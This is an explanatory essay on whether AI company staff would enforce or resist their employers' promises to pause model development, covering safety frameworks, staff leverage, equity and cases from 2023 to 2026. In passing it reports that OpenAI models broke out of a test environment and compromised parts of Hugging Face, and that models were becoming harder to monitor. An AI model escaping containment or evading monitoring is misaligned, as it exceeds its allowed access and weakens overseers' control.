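# AI company employees as enforcers or opponents of a developer pause

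## What a developer pause is and what staff can do about one

In a developer pause, an AI company halts the training, internal use or release of some or all of its new models because of the risks they pose. Several frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) have made pause promises, which are public statements of the conditions under which they would halt. Executives would order the pause, but employees would have to carry it out and share the losses. If a company met its conditions for a pause but didn't order one, its employees would be among the few people who knew.

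Their record so far suggests that staff could either enforce or oppose a pause. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he got his job back. In July 2026 employees of rival AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down, in a statement that had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026). A workforce that can defeat a board could in principle force a company either to keep a promise to pause or to break it.

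### What a company can pause

A pause on training stops the work that makes a model more capable, including the later rounds in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. A pause on release keeps a finished model from customers. A developer can also pause its own use of a model, which matters more than it did a few years ago. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A developer that holds back only the release can still use the new model to help build its successor. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal activities with Astra, an unreleased model, wherever they fell short of its stricter security rules.

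Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would go further by having a developer also restrict access to similar models already on the market and hold back related research that could help others build the same thing. They also recognised that little would enforce these measures. Customers notice a missing release, but nobody outside a company can easily tell whether a training run has stopped. One remedy they suggested was a whistleblower programme that would let employees tell a trusted outsider.

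A developer pause can be full, stopping all new model development, or partial, stopping only some training runs or uses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes partial pauses in which the company suspended some training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer, while smaller-scale work continued. Staff can probably accept a partial pause more easily, since researchers can move to other projects. It also gives them more to argue about, such as which activities it covers and how much has to change before those activities restart.

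A developer can pause alone or together with others. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses first, the others hear of it and pause work on similar models, and all of them resume only once they meet safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions: a voluntary one that relies on public pressure, an agreement among developers, one that uses a shared auditor, and a legal duty. Alaga and Schuett saw competition law, which forbids many kinds of agreement between rivals, as one of the main obstacles. In 2026, the industry uses the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing development, usually across several companies at once. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, makes a similar proposal that combines shared safety standards with limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

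Anyone trying to work out what employees want has to distinguish a pause by one company from a joint pause by several. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, researchers and influence to rivals that do not, so an employee can consistently oppose a pause by only her own company and support a joint one.

### Safety frameworks

Most pause promises appear in a safety framework, a public document in which a company states which model capabilities would trigger which safeguards, and sometimes a halt. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as an if-then commitment. For example, if a model becomes able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company must have stricter protections in place. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the existing frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twelve companies had published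 one by December 2025. Nine had set conditions for halting release and eight for halting development. Meta, for instance, wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the danger. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own rules may now face legal consequences as well as damage to its reputation.

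In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote had already allowed the company to lower its protections if competitors did not match them. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only while it has a clear lead, or while all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

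Under an if-then promise, someone has to decide whether the condition has been met. Anthropic found this harder than it had expected. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the same tests could not establish that it was high. A company also has a motive to leave the question open when the answer would require it to stop. Employees run and interpret the tests, which gives some of them more influence over a pause than their rank would suggest.

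Senior leaders make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that the company's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

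### Exit, voice and the forms of staff action

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways a dissatisfied member of an organisation can respond. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Hirschman argued that a believable threat to leave makes managers listen, but that easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about a decline, and would have objected loudest, tend to leave first. At an AI company, the researcher most troubled by a broken pause promise may resign and leave the matter to colleagues who worry less.

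How much either response achieves depends on staff leverage, which is how much employees can hurt a company by leaving, refusing work or speaking out, compared with what the company loses by giving way. If executives believe a pause would permanently end their lead, even a damaging walkout may not persuade them to pause.

Employees can act in the following ways, nearly all of which are open to opponents of a pause as well as to supporters.

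- Objecting internally costs little and can reach the people who decide. Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of its safety policy, anonymously if they like, and the board receives quarterly updates on such reports. Colleagues who think the safety tests too cautious can object too, and managers under pressure to release may find them easier to agree with.
- Refusing work slows a project if few others can do it. Usually a manager can reassign the task. People who dislike a pause can also refuse, for example by balking at a transfer to safety work.
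- Withholding a sign-off can stop a model outright where the company's rules require the signature; where reviewers only advise, management can overrule them. Some staff do have a brake within reach. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. A reviewer who signs too readily, on the other hand, removes the occasion for a pause.
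- Reporting to a regulator matters most for training and internal use, which outsiders cannot see. It works best where the company may have broken a law. A company that fears such reports might respond by writing vaguer promises or telling its staff less.
- Speaking publicly raises the cost to a company's reputation of pressing on. Anthropic has undertaken not to use non-disparagement terms, contract clauses against criticising an employer, in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns. An employee can equally tell the public that a pause would hand the lead to a less careful rival.
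- Signing a letter lets management and governments see how many people share a view. Each signer risks little, so a long list of names is weak evidence of what those people would give up, and staff who want development to continue can organise a letter of their own.
- Resigning deprives the company of skill and may alert the public, but it ends the leaver's voice inside. A capability researcher who quits in frustration at a pause may carry on with the same work at a competitor.
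- Threatening to resign together is the strongest of these moves, because a company can replace one researcher far more easily than half a department. It takes coordination, since whoever moves first risks moving alone. One answer is a conditional pledge, which binds a signer only if a stated number of others make it too. OpenAI's staff used a joint threat to reverse their board's decision in 2023, and a workforce opposed to a pause could do the same.

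### Different groups of staff

Safety researchers test models for danger, work on making them behave as intended, or design safeguards. A pause gives them time and sometimes priority. During its halts in August 2026, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first. Capability researchers, who make models more powerful, stand to lose most in the short run. OpenAI acknowledged that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". How a pause affects researchers' work doesn't show what they believe. A capability researcher may fear the next model as much as her colleagues do, and still find that a pause stops her project while a colleague's continues.

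Product and sales staff schedule their work around release dates, so holding back a release would disrupt their plans immediately. A halt to training would barely affect them at first because they could keep selling existing models. They also do little of the work that a training pause would interrupt, so the weight of their objections would come from their ability to tell executives what customers will do.

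Executives are also employees, and often large shareholders, but they make the decision that everyone else is trying to influence, which complicates any count of staff opinion. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the July 2026 statement. The statement's signatures therefore cannot all count as staff pressure on executives.

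### How staff own and sell shares

Many employees own part of the company they work for, or expect to. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees were about to become billionaires or be worth tens of millions of dollars. A few arrangements determine when that money becomes theirs and when they can spend it.

Vesting is the schedule by which an employee comes to own promised shares over years of service. An employee who is promised 4,000 shares in equal parts over four years owns 2,000 after two years and forfeits the rest if she leaves then. Even the shares she owns are hard to sell while the company is not listed on a stock exchange. A tender offer is an arranged sale in which investors buy shares from employees of an unlisted company. A stock market listing lets the public trade the shares, but insiders usually cannot sell during a lock-up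 period, which often lasts about six months after the listing.

These dates affect how much a pause would cost an employee. If the company announces a pause shortly before a tender offer, investors may lower their price or withdraw. During a lock-up, staff could not sell if the share price fell. After they have sold, a pause costs them less, and savings make it easier for someone who had stayed for the shares to resign over a broken promise.

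### Three views of what staff would do

On one view, employees make a company more likely to keep its promises to pause, because they can see when the conditions for a pause have been met and the company cannot do without them. Others think employees make a pause less likely, because their shares, careers and attachment to the work favour carrying on, and many would back a leader who wanted to. A third view is that employees have little influence of their own and get their way mainly when executives, investors or a rival employer already want the same thing. People who hold these views disagree about whether money outweighs worry about AI for most staff, and whether hiring changes that balance. They also disagree about whether a threat to resign is believable when the company can find replacements, and whether safety researchers or whistleblowers can stop anything that executives want to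 continue. Finally, they dispute how much staff contributed to the partial pauses of 2026, or to the outcomes of older cases in which scientists turned against their own projects.

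## The view that staff hold companies to their pause promises

People who see employees as enforcers expect executives to keep a pause promise because breaking it would drive away researchers the company would struggle to replace. When OpenAI halted some of its work on new models in August 2026, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of its researchers would leave without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, made a more general version of the argument in 2019. He advised researchers who disliked what a company was doing to "vote with their feet", because researchers were scarce.

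Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and a company that loses them loses time and knowledge, often to a rival.
2. Staff see evidence about dangerous models that outsiders do not, so they can tell when the company has met its own conditions for a pause.
3. Many of them took the job partly because the company promised to be careful.
4. A company that broke its promise would therefore lose some of its staff and the trust of others.
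5. Executives can foresee this, so they keep the promise.

The argument doesn't require every employee to care about safety, only enough of those whose departure would hurt.

### Scarce skills and bargaining power

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) explains why AI workers might have this kind of power. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, reviewed their campaigns from 2013 to 2019. In the best-known one, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield explained such successes using bargaining power, a concept from labour economics that resembles staff leverage but also includes how well workers can bear their own losses if the two sides fail to agree.

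Belfield checked AI workers against five factors that affect bargaining power and found four in their favour. The companies sold services that needed constant upkeep, often to consumers who might react to bad publicity. They relied on highly skilled people and could not operate with only a few staff. Demand for those people exceeded supply. The workers also seemed willing to act together or leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. The fifth factor, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers because few tech workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

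He doubted all of this would last. Universities were training more specialists, and a larger workforce less centred on the same few conferences might share fewer values. He also expected workers to lose some power if companies moved from research to applying known methods, which takes less skill.

Evidence since then is mixed. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain defeated OpenAI's board in the 2023 staff revolt, once Microsoft had guaranteed a job to anyone who left. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites some evidence that large AI companies have since taken on more military work, one of the subjects Belfield covered, with less resistance from their workers.

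High pay suggests that the best people are still scarce. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was paying base salaries of $400,000 and more. But the company also wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its models "increasingly perform our research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). As models do more of the research, executives have less reason to fear that staff will leave.

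Anthropic's employees have gained a formal say that the workers Belfield describes lacked. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a class of shares, issued to employees other than the co-founders, that carries votes on a limited set of matters but no financial rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees could use their votes to oppose a trust that wanted a pause as easily as to oppose executives who refused one.

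Belfield's analysis also applies less well to a pause than to Project Maven. He described employees as veto players, people who must agree before the status quo can change. Google's managers wanted to take on something new, and staff could block it by refusing to help. An AI company is already training models, so staff who want a pause are asking for the change themselves. A defender of the analysis can reply that staff can still refuse to do the work each new training run requires, which holds as long as enough of them refuse at once.

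### What staff know and why they joined

The claim that staff have better evidence than outsiders is easy to support. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". Korbak, for example, had investigated why OpenAI's newest models were becoming harder to monitor by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. He was also the technical contact for outside evaluators after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few outsiders could have learned as much about either problem without the company's help.

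They wrote the letter because OpenAI had fired all three of them the week before. They believed the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three also warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That matters to the enforcement argument because researchers who are afraid to mention a broken promise cannot add to any threat of departures, and reporting channels help only if people trust them.

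There is also good evidence that many staff joined because of safety concerns, at least in the early years. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community. The company still tells staff in its statement of values that "the mission is what we're all here for", and in its prospectus it acknowledges internal concern about catastrophic risk. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of the Pacing the Frontier petition. The petition concerned the whole industry, so it is weaker evidence of how many of them would want OpenAI to stop alone.

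Anthropic's history is perhaps the best example of how losing employees' trust can hurt a company. Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and some added that personal conflicts had played a part. Anthropic's market value had reached about $1 trillion by late November 2026, though few executives can expect one group of departing employees to build a competitor that large.

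Smaller losses followed in 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team working on the risks of future AI, resigned in May and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then took a very similar job at Anthropic, and Fortune (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI might be helping its rivals recruit. OpenAI had to reassure the public about its commitment to safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). By August, nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher quoted in Fortune (2024).

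These departures are evidence that disappointed staff leave, but weaker evidence that leaving changes what a company does, since a company can offer reassurances far more easily than it can halt a training run. The departures also removed many of the people most likely to object next time.

### Departures that never happen

Resignations rarely stop a company, but defenders of the view argue that the threat of resignations can work without being visible. If executives foresee that staff would leave over a broken promise, they pause, and then nobody has a reason to resign.

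Suppose an executive believes that losing more than 20 senior researchers would set her company back further than a pause would. If 30 would leave over a broken promise, she pauses and keeps them all. If only 10 would leave, she carries on and loses 10. An outsider counting resignations would find none if staff had enforced the promise and 10 if they had failed to. Resignation counts therefore understate the influence of staff, and can even be higher where staff had less influence.

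Freedman's claim about OpenAI is one example. He was describing people who stayed, and he didn't estimate how many would otherwise have left. Axios listed four senior figures who had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, but did not report that any of them had left over a broken promise. Even on Freedman's account, staff were one influence among several, because he thought the length and strength of the company's efforts would also depend on market pressures and on how hard it was to verify internally that its models were behaving as intended.

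If no one resigns, it could be because executives kept a pause promise for fear that staff would quit, or because staff didn't care about the promise. Telling these apart would require knowing what executives were thinking before they decided.

Internal messages could show this most directly, for example if managers had discussed who might quit before they discussed the test results. Such messages sometimes become public. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on messages from the company's internal Slack chat. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman, the president, told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund focused on AI. A leader can withhold a donation far more easily than a company can halt its main product, so the episode is weak evidence about a pause.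 But it shows that objections can change a decision without a wave of resignations, and that chat records can preserve how it happened.

Testimony would help too, particularly from board members or executives who took part in the decision and were questioned under oath. Witnesses would still have reasons to slant their accounts. Executives prefer to credit their own principles, and former staff may overrate what their colleagues achieved. When OpenAI announced its pause, Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if models' capabilities got ahead of safety work. He may have meant it, but an executive who paused for fear of resignations would have had good reason to write the same thing.

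The timing of a decision is easier to check, but it is harder to tell from timing whether staff influenced the decision. On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted Dan Shipper, who runs a company called Every, on the "real concern internally" among researchers. OpenAI announced its pause eight days later, but it may not have been responding to staff. It had already delayed Astra by the 10th, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company described its two-week halt to training in the past tense. Executives may have made up their minds before the worry spread. The Hugging Face break-in could also have alarmed executives and staff independently.

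Two kinds of case would be better evidence of whether staff pressure leads companies to pause. If executives paused after researchers objected, even though they thought the danger was exaggerated, staff pressure would be the most likely explanation. A pause that came before most staff had heard of the danger is very unlikely to have been a response to protest, though executives might still have feared how staff would react later.

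### When staff disagree about whether a promise is broken

The weakest premise of this view is that employees could tell when their company had broken its promise, and would agree about it. Most conditions for a pause leave room for judgement. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of danger in its framework, which it was already rewriting. A manager who wanted to go ahead could have argued that nobody had shown the model to be critical. A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its own most capable models did not need one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. An employee who disagreed would have had to find the flaw in that report and convince her colleagues.

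Some conditions also depend on facts that staff cannot see. Anthropic's current promise to delay a model, for instance, depends partly on its competitors. Its researchers know their own models well, but they have little more access to a rival's safeguards than other outsiders do.

Even employees who agree about the danger can draw different conclusions from it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But Hubinger was still in his job, and he stressed that the risk from current models was low.

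A company can also rewrite a promise before anything triggers it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, describes how Anthropic did this. Its 2023 policy "implicitly" required a temporary halt to training if the models outgrew their safeguards. The company replaced some numerical thresholds with descriptive ones in October 2024, and the February 2026 rollback followed. Over this period, traders in a prediction market on whether the policy would ever lead to a pause cut their estimate from about a third to 2%. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic made several such changes without openly acknowledging them. It urges staff to demand much stronger governance or reconsider their work on capabilities.

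Defenders of this view can reply that employees hold a company to what it told them when they joined, not to the exact wording of its policy, as a court might. One longtime critic of Anthropic claims that its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens. The story is secondhand, but if staff did think of the policy that way, careful wording would not have protected executives from their anger. Vague wording may even make executives more cautious, because they can't be sure which decisions their best researchers will see as a betrayal. Staff also don't have to be unanimous, since a handful of resignations among the people who run the safety tests could do serious damage.

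Staff can also press for conditions that are easier to check. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI not to go ahead with developments that make its models harder to monitor for as long as it relies on that monitoring for safety. Researchers who measure how easily the models can be monitored would probably notice a breach. But someone still has to be in a position to declare one, and OpenAI has split up the team that used to decide whether a model had reached a critical threshold. Senior people inside the product teams, whom the company has not named, now make that decision, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

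The defenders' reply is most convincing after a sudden event that everyone in the company has heard about, such as the Hugging Face break-in, because staff can all ask at once why work is continuing. They have no such moment when a company revises its commitments gradually. Anthropic had recruited heavily from the safety community and still dropped its commitment to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone if competitors were racing ahead. Employees who accepted his reasoning would not have felt betrayed, so executives would have had little reason to fear they would leave.

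## The view that staff push against a pause

Some observers expect staff to give executives a reason to delay or avoid a pause. Even a conscientious employee who takes the dangers seriously could want to keep working because she would lose money, believes in the company's mission, is attached to her work and colleagues, or fears that rivals will overtake an idle team or hire away its members.

Money is the most obvious of these motives, but it does not decide every employee's position. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he resigned from Anthropic, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. The other three motives could also influence an employee who owned no shares.

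### Belief in the mission

Some staff think AI does so much good that delaying it is harmful. In a 2025 online discussion, *Safety researchers should take public stance*, an OpenAI employee reported feeling good about accelerating capabilities "to build technology that helps more people". The same employee opposed any pause because it would deprive people of the benefits and break promises. Another objection was that computing power would accumulate during a ban, so progress could jump once the ban ended.

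This is a moral argument as much as a commercial one. If the next model would help doctors find a treatment a year sooner, a year's pause would mean that patients die waiting for it. But the conclusion depends heavily on how great the danger is. The OpenAI employee thought the odds of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were "tiny", and would have supported a ban on dangerous superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before anyone built it. A colleague who put the odds at 10% could agree about the benefits and still want a pause.

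An employee who is more worried about AI might still keep building it because someone less careful would otherwise take the lead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that the most senior employees were the most concerned. If he is right, a company's leading researchers would not necessarily support a halt, even if they fear AI.

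Joe Carlsmith explained this reasoning in a November 2025 essay on leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He still expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a company at the frontier can set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of what it finds and support suitable regulation. He wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company build superintelligence yet, but that this did not mean Anthropic should shut down alone.

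Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework, was more definite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post about the company's decision to drop its pause commitment, he argued that stopping alone would probably backfire under present conditions. He expected companies to spend a long time unable to show either safety or danger, as Anthropic had been after its biology tests. He argued that a company that paused then would look alarmist, and its rivals might find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thought a company that fell behind might have less success in asking for regulation, because the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw.

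The problem with this argument is that staff at several companies can each believe theirs is the careful one. It can also justify almost any level of risk, as long as a rival seems worse. Carlsmith and Karnofsky both accept that Anthropic might one day be right to stop alone. But Karnofsky doubts that anyone could write down the conditions in advance, and Carlsmith wished he were more confident that the company would stop when it should.

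Others dispute that a lone pause would achieve little. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a 2026 critique, argues that Anthropic's case ignores many of the effects a lone pause could have on everyone else. An employee who had opposed a pause because she wanted to make the whole industry safer could, if persuaded by this argument, support one for the same reason.

### Attachment to the work and to colleagues

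There is less evidence for attachment as a motive, partly because people seldom offer it as an argument. A researcher who has spent a year preparing a training run will want to know whether it works, and a halt may also break up a team she likes. She can want to finish the run and keep the team together without believing that the model is safe.

Carlsmith came close to describing this when he worried that "commercial and institutional momentum" might keep Anthropic going after it ought to stop. He also worried that working there would affect his judgement, since the company might be an echo chamber and people absorb the views of those around them. He had already published his main views on AI, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with him. A recruit who hadn't done either of these things might find it harder to notice their views changing.

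Attachment can also keep a supporter of a pause quiet. In the 2025 discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind declined to call publicly for a ban on the most advanced AI, first because a ban was not politically realistic. The researcher also expected that colleagues might resent the trouble such a statement caused the company, and that this would reduce the researcher's influence there. An Anthropic employee who worked on capabilities, however, reported regularly telling colleagues that a global moratorium would be an improvement. The employee had not found this particularly damaging, but doubted that it would be as easy at other companies.

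### Fear of losing ground

Researchers may also worry that their team would fall behind if it stopped while others continued. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of rival companies, Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, said he expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly raise the stakes. He meant this as a reason for concern, but the same speed could leave a capability researcher's methods out of date after six months away from the largest models.

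Rivals may also hire people whose work has stopped. OpenAI faced this risk on a small scale in 2025, when it gave its entire staff a week off while Meta was recruiting its researchers, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* describes. One research leader warned staff that Meta "will take advantage" of the break to press them for decisions while they were isolated, according to Coinlive's *OpenAI Forces Week-Long Shutdown to Counter Meta’s Aggressive Talent Raid*, based on Wired's reporting. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something".

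The episode shows that OpenAI's leaders thought people were easier to poach when they were away from work, even for a single week before returning to the same projects. It does not show that idleness made anyone leave, because Meta had been hiring before the break. During a long pause, a rival could offer people the chance to keep training the most capable models, which OpenAI could not match with money.

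### How staff can shorten a pause without protesting

These motives can weaken a pause even if employees never petition or make threats. A chief executive who expects capability researchers to leave during a long halt can shorten it, or define it so narrowly that most of them still have work.

Suppose a company needs six months to build the safeguards it promised. The chief executive expects 40 senior researchers to leave if the company halts for six months, but only five if it halts for one. She also believes that 30 others would resign if she ignored the promise altogether. She would lose the fewest people with a one-month halt, as long as those 30 accept it as keeping the promise. She might get a similar result by stopping only the largest training run. Outsiders would see that the company had paused without complaints from its staff, but the safeguards would still need another five months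 of work.

The example uses the same reasoning as the case for staff as enforcers, in which executives act on resignations they expect. Whether staff pressure favors or opposes a pause depends on whose departure would hurt the company more. A short or narrow pause may be attractive because few supporters or opponents of a pause would quit over it.

An executive can also avoid a pause by deciding that the condition for it has not been met. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive in their analysis of the new policy. Karnofsky attributed the pressure to the damage a pause could do to the company as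 a whole, so his account does not show how much of it came from the prospect of losing staff.

OpenAI's response to Meta is more direct evidence that fear of departures changes what executives do. After Meta hired eight OpenAI employees in two weeks, OpenAI began "recalibrating" pay, according to Entrepreneur's *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’*. Executives who will spend money to keep researchers may well also consider how researchers would react when they set the length of a halt, although raising salaries is much easier than changing a research plan and doesn't make anyone less safe.

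Employees could also weaken a pause in how they carry it out. Karnofsky observed that people who find a safety measure unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter while neglecting its spirit. During a halt to large training runs, a frustrated team might split its project into several small runs. This would obey the rule, and managers might be reluctant to investigate.

OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 was short and narrow, as we would expect if staff push against a pause. But Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company tightened and tested its research environments during the two-week halt. A company with a specific security problem might choose a short, narrow halt whatever its staff wanted.

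### Which pauses staff would resist most

If this view is right, staff should resist long halts more than short ones. During a two-week halt, a researcher can analyse old results and is unlikely to miss much. During a year-long halt, her shares may lose value, her team may break up and competitors may release several generations of models. Resistance might also grow if executives keep extending a halt, even among people who accepted the original dates.

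Staff are also likely to resist a halt by one company more than a halt by all of them. If every serious competitor stops, a less careful company cannot take the lead, and staff cannot move elsewhere to keep training frontier models. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium thought working on capabilities at Anthropic was probably good on balance, because it gave the company more influence. But that employee would probably have quit if large fractions of staff at other companies had felt the same way. Karnofsky would not want Anthropic to continue with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative.

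A joint halt would not win over everyone. Someone who opposes a pause because it delays the benefits of AI has more reason to object when all companies stop, since nobody is left to deliver them. Compared with a halt by one company, a joint halt should therefore reduce opposition most where staff mainly fear being overtaken, as Coxon says they do at Anthropic, and less where they mainly believe in the benefits or are just absorbed in the work.

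How employees react to a pause by "all" companies also depends heavily on which companies that includes. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September 2026 that the country could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. An employee who agreed with him would regard a pause by every American company as one-sided, and might resist it almost as strongly as a pause by her own company alone.

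### Capability researchers who ask for a slowdown

One objection to this view is that many capability researchers have publicly asked for a slowdown, so they seem unlikely to undermine a pause. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, as well as Chen, who had been upset by Meta's recruiting the year before. In September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

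But a researcher may want everyone to halt and still prefer the present race to a halt by her company alone. She can then sign the statement and later argue against a pause at her own company without contradicting herself.

The text she signed fits both positions. The signatories wrote that each company is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and they addressed their request to the US government, not to their employers. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and concluded that these actors had to coordinate. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposes coordination among companies and governments.

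Karnofsky has taken both positions. Before he joined Anthropic, he wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that "if it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He meant a global pause backed by regulation, and he was less sure about more limited ones. In 2026 he helped remove the commitment that might have made Anthropic pause alone. He believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by any single company as an opportunity. People who share that belief could support a joint slowdown for years while opposing each pause their own company could make.

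This reply shows that someone can hold both positions, but not that most signatories do. Some might welcome a halt by their own company, but the statement did not cover one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved. It would be more telling to ask staff how long they would support a halt at their own company if its closest rival kept training.

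## The view that staff have little independent influence

The first two views disagree about whether staff push for or against a pause, but both assume that executives listen to them. A third view holds that executives, investors, rivals and governments decide whether a company pauses, and that staff look powerful only when they want what one of these groups already wants.

Whether staff had independent influence depends on what would have happened if they had wanted something else while everyone else still wanted the same things. If a company would have halted a training run even with staff who did not care about safety, its staff did not cause the halt, no matter how many of them had asked for it.

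### Who makes the decision

Anthropic's voting rules give its staff little formal power. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Employees who own ordinary shares can vote on those general matters, but the co-founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. The special employee shares give staff more say on only a few matters.

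Investors also influence executives. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* pointed out that both companies filed confidentially for stock market listings in June 2026, within about two weeks of publishing warnings about the speed of AI development. Once listed, they would face pressure to grow every quarter.

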